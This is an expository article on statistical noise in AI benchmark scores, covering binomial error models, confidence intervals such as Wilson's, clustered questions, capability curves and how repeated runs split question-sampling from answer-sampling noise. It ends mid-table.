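# Noise in AI Benchmark Scores: Binomial and Other Error Models, and How to Estimate the Size of the Noise

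## What a benchmark score measures and where its error comes from

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same set to many AI models and compare the results. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice science questions, some of mathematics problems, and some of "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer, for instance to fix a bug in a program. Every score contains some error, which statisticians call noise. A model that scores 62% on one run might score 59% on the next, or 65% on other questions of the same kind, without being any better or worse. Readers need to know how large the noise is before they can conclude from a higher score that one model is more capable than another. The size of the noise depends on where the score lies between the bottom and the top of the scale.

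### Scores and expected scores

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each question. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or a value in between if the grader gives partial credit or averages several attempts. A model's score is the average of its row. If every value is 0 or 1, the score is the share of questions the model got right. The number of questions varies widely between benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,257; SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems from GitHub, has 500; and Terminal-Bench, a set of system administration tasks, has 89 in the version the chapter lists.

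A model can score above zero by guessing. On four-option questions, blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the test's chance level, written c, is 0.25. A model that scores 27% on such a test has shown almost no ability beyond guessing.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that evaluations are inferences, though they look like measurements, because anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of how capability produces scores. The simplest such theory is classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century and treats the observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages zero. For AI models, the natural counterpart of the true score is the expected score, μ, the average score that a model of a given capability would obtain on the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*,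 adds the assumption that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The skill of interest is then the average score over that whole population, of which the benchmark is only a sample.

### Where the scatter comes from

Five things make an observed score differ from the expected one. The benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions of its kind (question-sampling noise). The model may answer the same question differently on different attempts (answer-sampling noise). Testers use different setups, including different instruction wording and computer memory. A model may have particular strengths that make it do better on one benchmark than its general capability would suggest. Some questions are faulty, because the answer key is wrong or nobody can complete the task.

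*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a small example of question-sampling noise. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models always give the same answer to the same question, so a second run would produce the same scores. Even so, B's lead is not reliable. If A can answer half of all the questions that might have gone into the test, the number it gets right on a random 100 has a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When errors follow the bell curve, about two results in three fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 19 in 20 within two. A could easily have got 45 or 55 on a different 100 questions, so a gap of two is not unusual.

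This noise doesn't matter when a test is meant to measure performance only on its own questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions, and the second is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Most claims about capability are about generalized accuracy, so the choice of questions matters for them.

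Answer-sampling noise arises because language models generate answers partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is picked. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but not question-sampling noise.

The setup can matter more than either. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model with the same scaffold scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing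 resources than under strict limits. Part of the gain came from fewer infrastructure failures, which fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. But above roughly three times the recommended resources, the model also began to solve tasks that it could not solve before, so the two setups were in a sense different tests. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

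The wording of benchmark questions can bias scores. Jo and Wilson rephrased benchmark questions for seven small open models and found that the original wording made scores as much as 15 percentage points too high or too low. A tester who runs the original wording ten times gets the same bias each time, which violates the classical assumption that errors average out.

Two models that are about equally capable overall can score differently on a benchmark because they are good at different things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on a general capability scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads Astra 167 to 164.

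The best-documented case of faulty questions is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the old version of the main set. If every faulty problem counted as a failure, a flawless solver would have scored 57% on that version.

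Different comparisons show different kinds of these errors. Running a test twice shows only the noise from sampling answers. If the questions drawn happen to be unusually hard, every model's score falls and the benchmark looks harder than it is. This error adds scatter between models only to the extent that the questions favour some models over others. A broken question that every model fails also lowers all the scores together, so it too makes the benchmark look harder.

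### The capability curve and its residuals

To judge how far a score has strayed, one needs a prediction of what it should have been. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chose about the simplest available. They supposed that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it, and they smoothed the corners into an S-shaped logistic curve:

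μ = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. When C equals D the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Far below D the expected score approaches 0, and far above it approaches 1. (The formula therefore suits tests on which guessing earns nothing, or scores from which the analyst has already removed the chance level.)

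The slope sets how wide a range of capability the benchmark covers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the Epoch Capabilities Index, compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The steeper curve covers a narrower range, with expected scores rising from 20% to 80% within about 13 capability points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

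A residual is the observed score minus the score expected from the fitted curve. Ho and colleagues fitted their curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Such residuals arise because no single number captures a model's capabilities, as Ho and colleagues concede. They are not due to luck and would probably recur on a second run, but they are just as misleading as luck to anyone inferring general capability from a single score.

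A noise model for residuals has to specify both an error shape and a noise scale, which are easy to confuse. The error shape is how the standard deviation of the score changes as the expected score moves between 0 and 1. The standard deviation might stay constant, or it might shrink towards both ends in proportion to √(μ(1 − μ)), as the binomial formula for independent right-or-wrong answers implies. The noise scale, written σ, is the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. Under the binomial formula, a benchmark of 20 questions and one of 2,000 have the same error shape, but their noise scales differ by a factor of ten. Evidence that scores scatter less near 100% is therefore informative about the shape but doesn't determine the scale.

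### From an error in the score to an error in capability

An error of four percentage points means little until one knows how much capability it corresponds to, and for that one needs the steepness of the curve. Write z for α(C − D). Then μ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − μ = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of μ with respect to z is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))², which is the product of those two expressions, and since z grows by α for each point of capability,

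dμ/dC = αμ(1 − μ).

A small change ΔC in capability thus changes the expected score by αμ(1 − μ)ΔC, so an error of s in the score corresponds to an error of s/(αμ(1 − μ)) in capability. When s is the score's standard deviation, this capability error is the benchmark's resolution at that capability level, roughly the smallest difference in capability that its scores can distinguish.

Take α = 0.2, close to ARC-AGI's slope, and s = 0.04. At μ = 0.5 the steepness is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so one capability point is worth five percentage points of score, and the resolution is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 capability points. Higher up the curve flattens, and the error shape begins to matter a great deal:

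| Expected score | Score gained per capability point | Resolution if s stays at 0.04 | Resolution if s shrinks as √(μ(1 − μ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 percentage points | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 0.39 | 10.2 | 2.9 |

Both columns get worse at high scores because the curve flattens faster than the error shrinks. But at 98% they differ by more than a factor of three, even though the noise scale and the curve are the same.

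The formula holds only for small errors. At an expected score of 95%, a score four percentage points too high would make the capability estimate 8.3 points too high, and a score four percentage points too low would make it 3.2 points too low, whereas the formula gives 4.2 points in both directions. Accurate error bars on the capability estimate are therefore asymmetric near the ends of the curve.

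Curves of this form come from item response theory, which models an examinee's chance of answering a question correctly from the examinee's ability and the question's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare students who took different exams on one scale. Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to a benchmark's overall score instead of to single questions, because many benchmarks lack question-by-question results.

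### Close races near the ceiling

Leading models now tend to score near the top of the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Anson Ho says that most benchmarks saturate within months and that really good ones may last a year or two. With the illustrative slope and noise scale above, the uncertainty in capability at a score of 98% is either about 3 points or about 10, depending entirely on the error shape. For comparison, the gap in general capability between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points.

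Claims of progress often rest on small differences. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 on a composite of several tests, and on a robotics test the top three models scored 79, 78 and 75. Such gaps may be real, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, notes that a two-point gap is frequently within the noise even with a few thousand questions. In its reanalysis of one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. On agentic coding tests, where differences in setup add error beyond the sampling noise, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 percentage points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

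## One run of a fixed set of questions: the binomial model

In the simplest case, a model answers every question on a benchmark once and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Probability theory then gives the shape and spread of the error distribution from the expected score and the number of questions, so the analyst doesn't need to fit either one.

### The standard error of a score

Take N questions drawn at random from a large population, and a model whose expected score is μ. Call its mark on one question X, which is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, X² always equals X, so the average of X² is μ as well. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of X² minus the square of the average of X:

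Var(X) = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of right answers has a variance of Nμ(1 − μ). The score is that number divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². The score's standard deviation, which statisticians call its standard error, is therefore

√(μ(1 − μ)/N).

The number of right answers follows the binomial distribution, which gives the binomial model its name. The formula covers the combined noise from sampling the questions and sampling the AI's answers.

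The error is largest when the expected score μ is 50%, and it shrinks equally on both sides, because μ(1 − μ) = 1/4 − (μ − 1/2)². On a set of 30 questions, a model with an expected score of 95% gets 1.5 wrong on average, and 94% of the time it gets between 27 and 30 right. A model with an expected score of 50% gets between 10 and 20 right about as often.

The table gives the standard error in percentage points for five benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

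| Benchmark | Questions | Error at 50% | Error at 80% | Error at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At an expected score of 50% the formula gives the noise scale, σ = 1/(2√N). Halving the noise takes four times as many questions.

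Dividing the score's standard error by the steepness of the capability curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives a resolution of 1/(α√(Nμ(1 − μ))). With N = 30 questions and α = 0.2, the resolution is 1.8 capability points at a score of 50% and 4.2 at 95%, even though the score's standard error at 95% is less than half of what it is at 50%.

### Partial credit

Some graders also award marks between 0 and 1. X² is then at most X, instead of always equal to it, so the average of X² is at most μ and the variance is at most μ(1 − μ). This is a case of the Bhatia–Davis inequality, and the variance equals μ(1 − μ) only if every mark is 0 or 1. For independent marks, the binomial formula therefore gives an upper bound on the standard error.

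The true error can be well below the bound. Marks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, but the formula assumes 1/4 at a mean of 50%, so it overstates their standard error by a factor of 1.7. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula even for benchmarks with fractional marks, which made those error bars too wide. Computing the variance from the marks themselves avoids this problem.

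The inequality also rules out an error that stays constant up to 100%. A whole score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), no matter how strongly the answers depend on one another, and this limit falls to zero at both ends. The limit is weak, since a constant error of four percentage points exceeds it only above 99.8%. If the questions are independent, the limit is smaller by a factor of √N.

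### Error bars for a single score

Miller's 2024 paper recommended printing the standard error in parentheses under the score, along with the number of questions, and taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as a 95% confidence interval. An interval computed this way should contain the expected score in 95% of repeated tests. The central limit theorem justifies this method, because it implies that the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve.

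Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether a score near a threshold has crossed it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, uses the example of a hypothetical safety threshold of 25% correct answers, and discusses whether a score of 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky. On 198 questions, the standard error at that level is 3.1 points, about 15 times the 0.2-point difference between those scores.

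The normal interval can go wrong because it uses the observed score in place of the unknown μ. If a model answers 30 questions out of 30 correctly, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/30) = 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 29 right, it runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, and the upper end also passes 100% with 27 or 28 right. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the answers with replacement and recalculates the score, doesn't help with a perfect result, because every resample is perfect too.

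Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every value of μ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated at that μ instead of at the score. For a perfect score the condition is (1 − μ)² ≤ 3.84μ(1 − μ)/N, where 3.84 is 1.96². Dividing both sides by 1 − μ and rearranging gives μ ≥ N/(N + 3.84), which for 30 questions is 88.6%. In general, with s for the observed score and z for 1.96, the interval is

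(s + z²/2N)/(1 + z²/N) ± z/(1 + z²/N) × √(s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N²).

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the centre shifts as if about four imaginary answers had been added, half of them right and half wrong.

The "exact" interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934) uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a value of μ if, at that value, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or the probability of a result at least as low, is below 2.5%. For a model that gets all 30 questions right, the interval runs from 88.4% to 100%, because a model with an expected score of μ gets all 30 right with probability μ³⁰, which equals 2.5% at μ = 88.4%.

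Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) offer a Bayesian alternative in *Position*. It starts by assuming that every expected score between 0 and 100% is equally likely (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the results. After S right answers out of N, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution (a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1) with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

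| Right answers out of 30 | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.1–67.9% | 33.2–66.8% | 31.3–68.7% | 33.1–66.9% |
| 29 | 90.2–103.1% | 83.3–99.4% | 82.8–99.9% | 83.3–99.2% |
| 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% | 88.4–100% | 88.8–99.9% |

In the middle of the scale the choice hardly matters. At the top, the normal interval is the odd one out. (A perfect score causes separate trouble when an analyst fits a capability curve, since the curve never quite reaches 100%.)

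Wilson's interval has begun to appear in published evaluations. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective behaviour in chatbots with 30 responses per condition, reports intervals of 88.6% to 100% where all 30 responses showed a behaviour and 0% to 11.4% where none did. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses Wilson's interval for agents because the normal interval has zero width at success rates of 0% and 100%.

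### How often the intervals contain the true value

Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper partly in answer to Miller. They agree that evaluations need error bars but object to basing them on the central limit theorem when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. To test the methods, they simulated benchmarks for which they knew the true expected score. They drew 100 expected scores uniformly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total. They repeated this with five random seeds. They computed an interval by every method for each set, then measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true value.

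With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval had only 92.5% coverage, and its coverage was even lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so its coverage was too high. Only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every number of questions.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all expected scores, and leading models tend to have expected scores for which the normal interval is worst. Suppose a model's expected score is 95% on a 30-question test. It gets everything right in 21% of runs, and the normal interval then has zero width and misses the expected score. The interval also misses in a few runs with unusually low scores, so its coverage under the binomial model is 78%. Wilson's interval has a coverage of 94% in the same case. In Anglin's simulations, which used 10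 to 250 observations, the normal interval often had a coverage below 90%, and occasionally 60% or less, when the expected score was high and there were fewer than 50 observations.

The normal approximation needs enough wrong answers as well as enough questions. With 198 questions and an expected score of 98%, a model makes only about four mistakes on average, and the normal interval's coverage is 90%, compared with 93% for Wilson's. Wang treats the central limit theorem as adequate above about 100 questions, which is reasonable for scores in the middle of the range but too lenient for scores near 100%. Bowyer and colleagues don't name a cut-off because they think the right one depends heavily on context. They accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, where Miller's procedure remains sound unless the score is extremely close to 0 or 100%.

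The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues instead drew true scores that clustered around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small tests, though the problem faded as the number of questions grew. An analyst who knows that a model is strong could choose a more suitable prior and get a narrower interval, but readers might reasonably distrust error bars that depend on the analyst's opinion of the model.

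The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which a confidence interval can't. Suppose model A gets 30 out of 30 and model B gets 28. With uniform priors and independent results, the probability that A has the higher expected score is 88%. The method also extends to sparse data from many tests. Luettgau and colleagues fit all models and benchmarks together, with a binomial model for each pass-or-fail result, so that a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. They designed this for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but it requires considerably more modelling and checking.

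For a single score, Wilson's interval is easier and about as good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends it, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at that size.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating the same problem into several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages.

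Miller's correction, which comes from the social sciences, estimates this dependence from the results. For every pair of questions in the same group, multiply the two marks' deviations from the overall score. If marks within a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive. Add them all up (counting each pair in both orders), divide by N², and add the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root is the corrected, or clustered, standard error. Miller applied it to real results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

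| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A formula from survey research explains why the ratios differ so much. If each group has m questions and a share ρ of the variance in marks lies between groups, grouping multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, and the standard error by the square root of the design effect. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and its ratio implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. RACE-H has about three per passage and a ρ of roughly 0.1.

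The most extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark whose questions are variants of a limited number of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models ρ averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark is only as informative as about 130 independent questions. At a score of 75%, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, which makes it impossible to separate three leading models that score within a point of one another.

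Grouping changes the size of the noise far more than the shape of the error. If ρ is the same at every expected score, grouping multiplies the standard error by a constant, so it is still proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)). This is a good approximation on *DiagnosticIQ*, where ρ stayed between 0.872 and 0.914 for all 30 models. The number of questions then no longer determines the size of the noise, but a binomial-shaped error with a larger σ still fits.

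The correction is least reliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by changing the details in fixed templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Ordinary confidence intervals stayed almost the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of Miller's correction, raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

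Qiu solves this by estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions. A pilot with 15 other original questions gave a ρ of 0.74, which implies a design effect of 7.7 for ten problems per template. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by the square root of the design effect gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. For Qiu's more concentrated samples on GSM-Symbolic, this correction brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

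Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage on small benchmarks. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around the overall one, and they knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative. Anglin has since tested one, which puts an effective number of questions into Wilson's formula. This number is N divided by the design effect, reduced further to account for the uncertainty that comes from having few groups. In Anglin's simulations with a ρ of about 0.1, coverage stayed close to 95%. For 100 problems from ten templates with a ρ of 0.74, the design effect reduces the effective number to 13 and the second adjustment reduces it to 10, so a tester would have done about as well with one problem per template.

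Analysts still have to decide which groups matter. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, but these differ from one another much less than mathematical templates do. Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034 across 129 submissions, and drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu grouped questions by subject and difficulty. The extra scatter that the design effect seemed to explain disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels. Groups therefore require wider error bars only if a new version of the benchmark would draw new groups, because a fixed quota of algebra and geometry problems doesn't add noise.

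### Comparing two models on the same questions

Miller's advice on comparing models has held up better than the interval formula. Suppose two models' scores have the same standard error. If the models answer different questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of a single score. If they answer the same questions, the analyst can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each question and compute the standard error of the differences. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and the subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty. When the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap shrinks to that of a single score.

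HumanEval is a programming benchmark with 164 questions. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by about 12 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant if the analyst compares only their total scores. If the analyst compares their results question by question, a gap of about 8 points is enough.

On small tests, the paired comparison also needs a better interval. Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian one, but Arawjo found that a modified normal interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and was much faster to compute.

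No choice of interval makes up for a lack of questions. Miller's formula for the number needed to detect a true gap in four comparisons out of five is 7.85 times the variance of the per-question difference, divided by the square of the gap. If two models each score near 50% and their right-or-wrong marks have a correlation of 0.5, that variance is 0.25, and detecting a gap of three percentage points takes about 2,200 questions. Miller suggests a minimum of 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example with a variance of 1/9 that uses the probabilities a model assigns to the correct answers instead of right-or-wrong marks. Of the five benchmarks in the first table above, only MMLU-Pro has enough questions by either standard.

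## Repeated runs on MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified: measuring the noise directly

The binomial formula gives the combined noise from sampling questions and answers, but a single run can't show how much comes from each. If a model gets a question wrong, it may be unable to solve it, or it may have had a 90% chance of answering correctly and missed this time. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking every question several times.

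### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the chance that a model answers question i correctly, so that the expected score μ is the average of pᵢ over all questions of that kind. The variance of pᵢ between questions is the average of pᵢ² minus μ². A single answer to question i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages out at μ minus the average of pᵢ². The average of pᵢ² cancels when these are added:

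Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The sum is the binomial variance for one question. Dividing by N gives the variance of the score, with question-sampling noise as the first term and answer-sampling noise as the second. If the model answers every question K times and the tester averages the marks, only the second term shrinks:

variance of the score = Var(pᵢ)/N + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(K × N)

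Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of the first 50 correctly and a 0.1 chance for each of the other 50. Its expected score is 50%. Every pᵢ is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between questions is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance of each answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which brings the total to 0.25. The standard error of one run is therefore 5 percentage points. Repeating the run on the same questions can't reduce it below 4, but a single run on twice as many questions would reduce it to 3.5.

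Two runs are enough for a first estimate of the split. The runs disagree on question i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the share of questions on which they disagree is an estimate of the answer part. In the example, they would disagree on 18% of the questions, which gives an estimate of 0.09.

The question part is harder to estimate, because a question's average mark over a few runs still depends partly on luck. With two runs, the variance of the average marks in the example would be 0.205 instead of 0.16. Wang subtracts the extra variance expected from luck. This correction matters most when the question part is small. In a test with five answers per question on MATH500, uncorrected estimates for comparisons between models were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

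Repeated answers also don't count as extra questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of AIME 2025, whose 30 questions Artificial Analysis was running ten times as of fall 2025. If a model gave the same answers every time, ten runs would be no more informative than one. But an analyst who treated the 300 answers as if they came from 300 separate questions could make any small difference between two models look statistically significant just by adding runs.

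### What repetition does for a single score

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) measured both parts of the noise for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, using five runs with each of two prompts. Treating all the runs as independent questions gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. For performance on these 99 problems alone, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary.

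Zhou also calculated the largest factor by which repeated runs could reduce the variance of each model's score. This factor is 1 plus the ratio of the answer part to the question part. It ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34, so even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. (In the example above, the factor is 1.56 and the narrowing is 20%.) These figures come from one benchmark at one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

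Repeating runs can still be worthwhile if new problems are expensive. For a given budget, the most precise number of runs per problem is the square root of the product of two ratios, the answer part to the question part and the cost of a new problem to the cost of a run. With Zhou's median ratio of the two parts, and a new problem that costs 25 times as much as a run, this is about three runs. Precision changes little near this number, and two or three runs are also enough to estimate the two parts.

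On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, so the scores varied between runs only because of answer-sampling noise, which here includes any randomness in the software around the model. DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold and 34.4% with another. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point with the first scaffold and 1.5 with the second. The binomial formula gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points for both, so answer-sampling noise accounted for about a quarter of the variance with the first scaffold and about half with the second. These shares are rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about 24%.

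Setting the temperature to zero, which in principle makes a model deterministic, didn't reduce the scatter for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in ten runs. The way the hardware splits up and batches its computations causes small rounding differences, which can change a word early on and send the agent towards a different solution.

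*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from this experiment showing that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain. The run counts apply only to these 500 tasks and a fixed setup. Devstral-2, another open coding model, averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, a difference that repeated runs with a single scaffold would not have revealed.

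### Why comparing models on the same questions changes the error

Repetition helps much more when the goal is to compare two models. If the models answer question i correctly with probabilities pᵢ and rᵢ, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question has two parts. The question part is Var(pᵢ − rᵢ), and the answer part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + rᵢ(1 − rᵢ). If the same questions are hard for both models, pᵢ − rᵢ hardly varies and the question part is close to zero. The two models' contributions to the answer part still add up, because their random variation on a question is independent.

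Take two models that both have a 0.9 chance on the same 50 questions and a 0.1 chance on the other 50. The table gives standard errors in percentage points:

| Runs per model | One model's score | Gap, same questions | Gap, different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 | 5.7 |

Real models don't match each other this closely. Suppose that the first model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on 10 of the 100 questions and the second has a 0.1 chance, that these chances are reversed on 10 others, and that the models have equal chances on the rest. The variance of the difference across questions is then 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128, and repeated runs cannot bring the standard error of the gap below 3.6 points. This error comes from the models' different strengths, and only more questions can reduce it.

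### Wang's comparison of all pairs

To measure the two parts of the noise, Wang collected millions of results on individual questions from many benchmarks and compared every pair of models on the same questions. Each model answered each MATH500 question about 1,000 times. The SWE-bench Verified results came from the public leaderboard, which has only one answer per model for each task, so they can be used to estimate the total noise but not the size of each part.

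Models with similar overall scores also tended to do similarly on individual questions, and pairing removes most of the question-sampling noise when this is true. On MATH500, the standard error of a gap due to answer-sampling was about twice that due to question-sampling, so the ratio of the variances was about four to one. Unlimited repetition would therefore cut the variance of the gap to a fifth and its standard error by about 55%. This is consistent with Zhou's limit of 23%, because Zhou measured the error of a single model's score, which includes the full effect of question difficulty, while most of that effect cancels in the gap between two models that Wang measured.

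Wang's online reference table shows the same change on two software benchmarks, using training-curve data from 150 models. SWE-bench Pro is a newer and harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. The standard errors are again in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Tasks | One score, total | One score, question part | Gap, total | Gap, question part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
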